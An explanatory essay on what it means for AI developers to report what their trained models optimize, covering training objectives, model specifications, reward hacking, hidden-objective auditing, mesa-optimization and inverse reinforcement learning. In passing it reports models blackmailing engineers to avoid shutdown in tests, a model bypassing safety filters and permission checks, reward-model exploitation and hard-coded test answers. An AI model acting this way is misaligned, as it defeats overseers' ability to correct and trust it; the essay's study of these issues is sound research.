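# Can AI developers truthfully report what their trained systems optimize?

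## How models are trained, described and checked

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Engineers build a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and run a training process that changes those numbers until the outputs score well on some measure. The model's behaviour comes from this process rather than from code written line by line. The most capable models are called frontier models, and the companies that build them include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies tell the public what their systems are for, and European law requires them to document what a model is "designed to optimise for".

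To report truthfully what a system optimizes, developers need to distinguish three objectives that people often conflate in ordinary speech. The *training objective* is what the training process rewards or minimises, such as prediction error. The *stated objective* is what the developer says the system is for. The *learned objective* is what the trained system consistently acts to bring about, including in settings unlike its training, though a given system may not have one. Developers write the training objective in code and the stated objective in prose, but they have to discover the learned objective.

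### What each stage of training pushes up or down

Training starts with prediction, in a stage called pretraining. The training program shows the network a stretch of text from web pages, books or computer code, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then looks up the token that really did come next and computes a penalty, the loss:

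$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{all the tokens before it})$$

If the network gave the right token a probability of 25%, the loss is about 1.39. At 50% it is about 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. For every parameter, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, minimizing only the average prediction error. The result, called a base model, continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce four more questions, because questions often appear in lists, as in exam papers.

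To turn the network into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on conversations, written by people or other models, in which an assistant answers well. The program runs the same calculation as before, so it still measures prediction error, though it usually counts only the assistant's tokens. Because the network generates text from its own predictions, it now writes like the assistant in these conversations.

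Examples run out where nobody can easily write the ideal answer. People can often still tell which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect such comparisons and train another network, a *reward model*, to imitate them. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard recipe adjusts its parameters until this formula fits the choices that people made:

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

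If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. A two-point lead means 88%. Next, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This training raises the reward model's score, which predicts what raters would have chosen. The score is an indirect measure of what raters did choose, and an even less direct measure of what is good for the person asking.

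For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the learned judge with an automatic grader that compares an answer with the known solution or runs the code against a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for language models, gives the quantity that this kind of training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

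Here x is the problem, y is an answer that the model π<sub>θ</sub> writes, and r is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The remaining term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. One common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer scores 0.75 above average and becomes more likely, while each failing answer scores 0.25 below and becomes less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards don't make any answer more or less likely.

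In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) writes that models learn form from examples, taste from a learned judge, and judgment from a grading program. Verma also mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The training program did exactly what its author had written, but the author had wanted accuracy.

No one installs a goal at any point in this sequence. The training code computes the loss or reward, and this calculation is not part of the trained network. The grader's score affects the network only by changing its parameters, and the developer releases the model without the grader. The released parameters produced high-scoring text during training. They may give the model a tendency to solve problems correctly, a tendency to produce whatever passes the check, or a set of habits that no short phrase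 describes. The training record could look much the same in each case.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document that describes the values it wants them to have, but the document still shapes them through familiar kinds of training data. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the January 2026 announcement of that document, Claude uses the text to produce synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. A passage on honesty therefore enters the network as text to predict or as a preference to match. This may work very well, but somebody still has to check afterwards what the training produced.

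### What developers publish

A *model specification* is a document in which a developer describes how it intends its model to behave. Anthropic's constitution is one example, and OpenAI has published another, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a target and "not a claim" that the company's models already match it perfectly. Its writers usually aim somewhere between the present and three months ahead. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short. Training may lag behind revisions of the text, it can teach the wrong thing by accident, and it can't cover every situation that users will create. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then misbehave in a new situation. The last reason bears most directly on learned objectives, because such a model would pass any test that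 resembled its training. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, but such tests can catch departures only in the scenarios that somebody thought to write.

The Model Spec comes close to answering the European question in a section headed "No other objectives", where OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI describes this as a commitment about its intentions. A company could fully keep such a commitment and still end up with a model that flatters people into staying, if raters scored flattery highly.

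Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a statement of Anthropic's intentions. They call the company's training methods "imperfect and imprecise" and expect that parts of Claude's character and conduct will not fit the vision in the document. The constitution covers the general-access Claude models but not some models for specialised uses. A specification read as a statement of intent is true if the company intends what the specification describes, whatever the model does.

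A *system prompt* consists of instructions and background that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. It can include a plain sentence such as "help the customer find a flight". This is the closest anyone comes to writing a goal into the system, but it works only to the extent that training has produced a model that follows such sentences. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, points out that the system prompt always goes into the model as input, whereas a specification may not. The same model can also run under different system prompts. In Chan's example, the chat prompt for xAI's Grok 4 included an instruction to take a truth-seeking, non-partisan view on certain loaded political questions, but the prompt for programmers' access did not.

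When developers release a new model, they report what they found in testing, rather than what they intended, in a *system card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same network with two different sets of safeguards. It is more than two hundred pages long and covers topics such as cyberattack skills, honesty and alignment, but its section on training data and process is less than a page. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some.

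According to the same card, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with those checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic adds that the model was trying to complete the user's task and was not pursuing any independent goal. This claim about a learned objective may well be right, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

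### The comparison with banks

Banks faced a version of this problem earlier. A bank's model is a calculation that turns data into an estimate the bank acts on. A credit score uses a borrower's income, debts and payment record to estimate the chance of default, and a loss forecast estimates how much a portfolio of loans or trades could lose in a downturn. If the estimate is wrong, or if staff use it for a purpose it doesn't suit, the bank may lend to the wrong people or hold too little money against its losses. A model's builders know it best, but they are poorly placed to judge it alone, because they tend to find their own assumptions reasonable and their standing may depend on the model passing. *Model validation* means checking that a model performs as expected for its stated purpose and use. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for validation to generally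 be done by staff who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result.

The comparison is useful because the record is long and much of it is public. US regulators issued guidance on validating models in 2000, broadened it in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. At least one large bank lost billions of dollars despite having validators and review committees, in a case that investigators later described in detail. The comparison is imperfect because a loss forecast can eventually be checked against the actual loss, while a claim about a chatbot's objective has no comparable outcome to check it against. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents as novel and rapidly evolving, so it gives even a bank that uses a frontier model no standard for validating it.

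### Knowing, saying and checking

Whether developers can truthfully report what their systems optimize involves three questions: whether the developer knows what the system optimizes, whether it reports this honestly, and whether anyone outside the company could tell.

Developers claim only limited knowledge of what their models pursue. Tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models found harmful behaviour in invented dilemmas, part of an industry-wide pattern that included models blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it was not clear at first what caused the failures, or which remedies would work in situations it had not tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to try to train a model that does not pursue unwanted goals, and to use monitoring and access limits in case it does.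 Developers would need these defences much less if they could directly determine what a model was pursuing.

A company can make a false statement about its model without lying. Suppose it wrongly says that its assistant aims at the user's benefit. The statement is a lie if the company rewarded long conversations and its staff know that the assistant now tries to prolong them. It is a mistake if the company rewarded ratings for helpfulness and its staff believe that the assistant aims to help, when it has come to aim at approval. Fines, whistleblower protection and searches of company emails can expose the lie, but they do little about the mistake. Someone has to investigate the model to find the mistake, because the emails would show only that the staff believed what they said.

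A company that has never checked what its model optimizes, but speaks as if it had, falls somewhere between lying and making an honest mistake. It may sincerely believe what it says, and may even be right, but its confidence misleads readers. Commercial incentives make this more likely. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude, and the same incentive could make a company slow to look for traits it would rather not find.

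Outsiders have less information about training than the developer does. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, a critique on an online forum, argues that so much of the constitution is deliberately vague that a lot depends on the training process, and asks Anthropic for at least the kind of overview it published in 2023. Such disclosure would help, but it would reveal the training objective and not the objective the model learned. Testing the finished model is also difficult, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists that awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests reveal about the model's behaviour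 outside them.

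## What it means to say a trained system optimizes something

A developer's statement that its assistant optimizes for helpfulness could mean at least four things. It could mean that training rewarded helpfulness or that the developer wanted helpfulness. It could also mean that the assistant acts as though it were pursuing helpfulness, even in situations that never came up in training, or that people get more help once the assistant is in use. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while the rest are false.

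### One system, four answers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a point for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same points, so the scores can't show which of the two the program has learned. To extend the paper's example, suppose a company built the program to guide visitors out of office buildings and installs it in one with blue doors and red fire extinguishers. If the program learned to head for red things, it will lead visitors to the extinguishers instead of the doors.

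| Reading of "the system optimizes X" | What makes it true | X in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training process rewarded X | Reaching a door |
| Intent | The developer wanted X | Getting visitors out |
| Behaviour | The system acts as if pursuing X in new settings | Reaching red objects |
| Effect | Putting the system to use increases X | Phone calls to reception |

The training reading is about the training objective, the intent reading is about the stated objective (if the developer is sincere), and the behaviour reading is about the learned objective. The effect reading doesn't require a goal at all. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything, though its designer did optimize.

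A chatbot that answers well may increase the time people spend on a site and the company's revenue, even if training never rewarded either and the model doesn't optimize for them. Rising revenue therefore wouldn't show that OpenAI had broken its commitment not to optimize responses for revenue, because that commitment is about intent.

Developers can answer the question under the training and intent readings from their own code and records. The effect reading requires comparing places or periods with and without the system. The behaviour reading poses most of the difficulty, because researchers disagree about what an objective is.

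### Judging an objective by behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define an objective purely by behaviour. A language model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across many kinds of setting, including some absent from training. The model may have several objectives at once, and they may conflict. None of them has to be the training objective or be represented inside the network. By this standard, they say, ordinary chatbots have the objective of being helpful.

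The requirement about new settings matters most, because systems that optimize different things can behave the same way in training. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Training might produce a language model that puts chocolate in recipes, or one that adds whatever it has learned that reward models score highly, which for now means chocolate. Both would write the same recipes. But if both were then given text stating that reward models also score needless blocks of computer code highly, only the second model would start adding them.

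Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model of this approval-seeking kind, which auditors later tried to diagnose. They wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws. Afterwards the model also exploited the other five more often, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. In another test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of them about a new flaw, and a question about a different article. The model sometimes exploited the new flaw in its answer. To rule out suggestibility, the team ran the same test with articles about the quirks of other groups, such as mathematicians, and subtracted the rate at which the model adopted those quirks. The difference was close to zero before the reward training and grew during it. The effect was much weaker when the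 team left out the documents about flaws, so the behaviour depended on what the model had learned about reward models.

A developer that rewarded helpful answers therefore has to go looking for settings where pleasing the scorer and helping the user require different answers.

What would count against a behavioural claim? The obvious evidence is a setting in which the system could have brought about X and did something else. But a system may also fail because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort with this measure:

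$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score of random choices}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{score of random choices}}$$

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is noisy. The researchers first ask the model separately to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 18 cm and the model's real towers reach 17 cm, the model scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that estimates heights poorly could still score 1 if it made full use of the skill it had.

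Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting limit of the method is that the experimenter supplies the goal. It can show that a model is slack in pursuing its assigned goal, but it can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to test.

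Goals may also be too easy to attribute. Hubinger and colleagues note that any object has a behavioural objective of sorts, since a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An objective is worth reporting only if it predicts something that a list of past behaviour would not. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes a related argument that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or coarse, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. The first of these problems applies to "being helpful", which is a very coarse goal.

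### Whether models have coherent preferences

If a model pursued X across many settings, its choices ought to hang together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Their formula gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency:

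$$P(\text{the model chooses } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the standard bell-curve function, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives about 84%. Such numbers fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), which appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

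Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit numbers to a fixed set of choices, so they tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. For each outcome, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best, by strengthening or weakening the feature that makes the outcome attractive. A ladder for the parrot might run from a sickly bird to a healthy one that talks. They kept the 100 ladders that survived human review and checks by GPT-5.5, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If a model really likes parrots for their health, a healthier parrot should win at least as often as a sicker one against the same alternative.

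GPT-5.4 kept the full order in 41.3% of these comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and in 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did so more often, in 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not rise with model size as it had in Mazeika and colleagues' results.

The test is harsh, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. Each ladder has six steps, and a single small dip fails the whole ladder. If each step independently kept its order 91.5% of the time, only about 59% of ladders would pass, which is roughly GPT-5.4's result with reasoning. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can rank very different outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about small differences. Both studies also had models choose between written descriptions, and those choices may not match what a model does with a user's files. Still, a model that optimizes X should choose more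 X over less when other things are equal, and on this evidence models often fail to do so.

### Looking for an objective inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A route planner qualifies because it compares routes by length, but a thermostat made from a bending metal strip would not, even if it reliably kept a room at 20 degrees. Under this definition, two systems could produce identical outputs and only one be an optimizer, because the definition depends on the computation each system runs.

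Training is a search through possible parameter settings. Hubinger and colleagues call this search the base optimizer, and they call its criterion (the training objective) the base objective. If training produces a network that runs its own search, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below" that they use as the opposite of "meta". The mesa-objective is the criterion for the network's own search. It is whatever criterion did well enough in training to be kept, rather than one a programmer wrote. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

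This vocabulary separates two kinds of failure. *Outer alignment* is the match between the base objective and what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* is the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Rewarding the maze program for reaching doors when the company wants it to reach exits is a failure of outer alignment. If the program plans its routes by searching for the shortest path to something red, that is a failure of inner alignment.

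A model can have an objective by the behavioural standard but not by the representational standard, or the reverse. Suppose a network has learned a huge number of habits that happen to produce helpful answers everywhere anyone has tried. It has the objective of being helpful by the standard of Marks and colleagues, but no objective by that of Hubinger and colleagues. Another network might search for plans that serve some objective but have had no opportunity to act on them, so observers would see no evidence of the objective. The representational standard matters because a system that searches can find new ways to achieve its objective in an unfamiliar setting, where learned habits may not work. Hubinger and colleagues admit, though, that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of coherent objective that worries them.

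A claim about an internal objective would be doubtful if researchers found no such search, or if they altered the supposed objective inside the network and the behaviour stayed the same. Few experiments come close to testing this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attempts it with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. The model had to cross a grid with walls to reach a goal square. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity and trained separate small networks, called probes, to infer from that activity what was on each square.

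The probes recovered an imprecise map that identified around 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal near its true position. The model's moves were the best available on this decoded map 82.5% of the time. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often moving sensibly toward the wrong location.

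This is suggestive, but it falls well short of finding an objective. The moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probes naming a single position where the network holds a fuzzy estimate. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but that also makes a chance match more likely. A more serious problem is that the probes read out where the goal was, which is information about the grid and not a criterion for scoring plans. The researchers also edited the network's internal activity to try to move the agent or the goal on the map. Edits to single layers had no effect on the model's choices at the positions where the probes had read the map. Only edits to all layers at once changed them, and only at certain positions in the text. A probe can read information that the network doesn't use at that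 point, so the causal link between the decoded map and the model's choices remains unproved.

### Reward as a shaper of habits

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, first published in 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained on reward will not necessarily end up wanting reward. Both standards can suggest that it will. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations it used just beforehand to spot the rubbish and pick it up. Training strengthens a computation about reward only if that computation was already there and contributed to the action.

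Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favour systems that seek reward over systems that seek something that reliably accompanies it. In the red-door maze, reward always comes with a door and the colour red, so high scores are no better evidence that a system seeks reward than that it seeks red. The evolution analogy illustrates the same point.

Turner also writes that a system would show it is a "reward optimizer" by reliably choosing to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This test is behavioural, so it doesn't require the network to represent reward internally. Cheating alone is not enough evidence. If a coding model writes the expected answers into its program to pass the tests without solving the problem, it may be trying to get reward, trying to pass tests, or repeating a trick that worked before.

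A note added to the essay in 2023 limits it to training methods that adjust behaviour directly and do not plan ahead. These include PPO, a common method for language models. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The dispute is partly about which algorithms the essay's claim covers, since a program built to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward plainly aims at reward.

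Language models are a harder case for Turner's view than the robot in the example, which starts out knowing nothing about reward. A language model has read about reward models before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner has since accepted that training might strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. Something close to this happened in the model built by Marks and colleagues, which learned to do what it believed reward models would score highly. But the researchers gave it those beliefs and then rewarded it for acting on them, so it is evidence that such a model is possible, but weak evidence about how often one would arise by accident.

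In the grid experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour looks partly like pursuit of a goal and partly like habit. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. "It optimizes for reaching the goal square" describes the model fairly well but omits its tendency to go for keys. If Turner is right about how training works, an accurate report on a language model may have to describe a collection of such tendencies rather than a single quantity that the model maximises.

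### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A system can also miss its stated purpose without any inner goal or misplaced habit. Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals buy software that scores patients by risk. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually full access to one widely used product, including its inputs, its scores and the quantity it was trained to predict. They named neither the product nor its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted.

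The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that the programme could reach the people who had them, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 with the patients' later costs and health.

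The software predicted patients' costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But it was a poor guide to their health. At the 97th percentile of scores, above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

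To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients with somewhat lower scores, but their judgement corrected only a small part of the gap.

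The claim that this software optimized for finding patients with high needs was arguably true on the intent reading. Sicker patients usually cost more, and Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of training target because the programme existed partly to save money. On the training reading the claim was false, because the software was trained to predict cost, and the other failures followed from that. The software's behaviour tracked need only as far as cost did. Its effect was to direct help towards people who were sicker than average, while passing over many Black patients who were as ill as the White patients it selected.

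In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, this was an outer alignment failure. The software learned to predict what it was trained to predict, but the developer had chosen a poor proxy. The developer's own records showed that the software predicted cost, so there was no hidden goal to discover and no need to examine its internal workings. A conventional accuracy check would still have missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by measuring how accurately they predicted cost.

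Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the same data, changing only the quantity to predict, and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
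| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three could plausibly serve as measures of need, and they performed similarly by the usual standards, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost, with the rest of the model unchanged, cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for spotting such badly chosen targets in the same case. The method needed records from only 1,024 patients, but those records had to cover health as well as costs.

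## Why behaviour alone does not identify an objective

The developer of the hospital software could have found the real target in its own records. No record lists a language model's learned objective, so an investigator might instead try to infer it from the model's behaviour. Researchers have studied this kind of inference since the late 1990s, mostly for robots, game-playing programs and people. They have found that many objectives usually fit the same behaviour, though some of this ambiguity is harmless and some can be removed.

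### Working backwards from actions to rewards

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to recover the reward. Ng and Russell proposed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a way to learn skills from demonstrations and to find out what a natural system optimizes.

Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is easier if we assume that the agent behaves as well as possible by the standard of that reward. Even then, many rewards fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. More data doesn't solve this, because the reward stays ambiguous even when the observer has perfect information about the best behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

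To choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed picking the one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The result therefore depends on their rule as well as on the behaviour.

### Different rewards with the same best route

Programmers often add small extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is called *reward shaping*. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four squares with a goal beyond the last one. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move between squares and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the programmer adds 3 points for every move to the right between squares. A move right now earns 2 points and a move left still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes right and back, and it can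 repeat this forever. Klassen quotes two researchers who had this problem in 1998. They rewarded a program for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add such hints safely. The programmer gives every state s (every situation the agent can be in) a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

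$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here a is the action, s' is the state it leads to, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the agent marks down rewards for each step of delay. Over a run of T moves, each potential along the way enters the total once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These cancel, and only the two ends remain:

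$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If γ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The rest depends only on the starting state, so the hints change the score of every way of behaving by the same amount and don't affect which one is best.

Klassen's bicycle has γ = 1, but every successful ride ends at the same goal, so the hints again add the same total to each. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four squares and 9 for the goal, riding straight from the first square to the goal earns 97 points without the hints and 106 with them. A ride that doubles back once earns 95 without them and 104 with them. Going back and forth now loses 2 points a lap, as it did before anyone added hints.

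An observer who sees the bicycle ride straight to the goal can't tell which of these rewards it was trained on. This hardly matters, because potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. A developer who reported R when the true reward was R' would therefore not mislead anyone about where the bicycle will go.

### When the ambiguity becomes harmful

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given behaviour. If an agent always acts optimally and, when several actions are equally good, sometimes takes each of them, an observer can construct every such reward function. The observer assigns any value to each state, then sets the rewards so that the actions the agent takes there deliver exactly that value on average, counting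 the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, and every other action delivers less. Because the other actions can fall short by any amount, optimal behaviour shows which actions the agent ranks highest, but not whether the alternatives are slightly worse or catastrophic.

An observer can learn more about an agent's objective from its mistakes. If the agent errs more often when less is at stake, and the observer knows exactly how the error rate depends on the stakes, the frequency of each error shows how bad the agent takes it to be. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of ambiguity then remain, one from potential-based shaping and the other from actions with uncertain results. As an example of the second, suppose pressing a button opens the left door half the time and the right door half the time. A reward of 10 for the left door and 0 for the right averages 5 per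 press, and so does a reward of 0 for the left and 10 for the right. Agents trained on these two rewards would press the button equally often. If an engineer then rewires the button so that it always opens the left door, a press earns 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever actions have different consequences in a new environment, we can choose any average payoffs for them, and some reward will produce those payoffs while fitting all the behaviour in the old environment. So even unlimited observation of behaviour in the old environment guarantees nothing about payoffs in the parts of the new one that work differently. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. It shows what is possible rather than what is likely, since training doesn't pick at random from all the rewards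 that fit.

### Separating goals from skill

These results assume that the observer knows how competently the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They write about inferring human preferences, but their argument applies to other agents too. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour and so contains all of the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Now define a reversed planner, −p, which flips the sign of any reward it receives and then acts as p would. It follows that:

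$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R)$$

A perfect maximiser of an objective R acts the same way as a perfect minimiser of R's opposite. For example, a chess program that is as good as possible at winning plays the same moves as one that is trying to lose but is as bad as possible at losing. Watching more games won't distinguish them, because they make the same move in every position.

The behavioural standard of Marks and colleagues requires only that conduct be consistent with an objective across many settings, so it accepts either description of the losing chess program. That program is a philosophical curiosity, but less extreme versions of the problem are common. If a coding assistant deletes a user's backups, it may be pursuing the user's goal badly or some other goal well. To choose between these explanations, an investigator has to assume something about the assistant's skill or measure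 it separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with their block towers. The assumption may be wrong, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the assumed pattern before the inferred reward becomes unreliable.

### A coin in a corridor

Suppose an agent always starts in the middle of a corridor, and in training a coin always lies at the right end. Afterwards an observer thinks "get the coin" and "go right" equally likely as its goal. Each kind of agent acts on its goal 95% of the time and slips the other 5%. The observer can update the odds after each move with Bayes' rule:

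$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{move}\mid\text{get the coin})}{P(\text{move}\mid\text{go right})}$$

When the coin is on the right, the probability of a move to the right is 95% under both goals, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them even, however many training runs the observer watches.

Then somebody moves the coin to the left end. If the agent steps left, the fraction is 95/5, or 19, so the odds become 19 to 1 and the probability that the agent's goal is the coin rises to 95%. If it steps right, the same calculation gives 95% for "go right".

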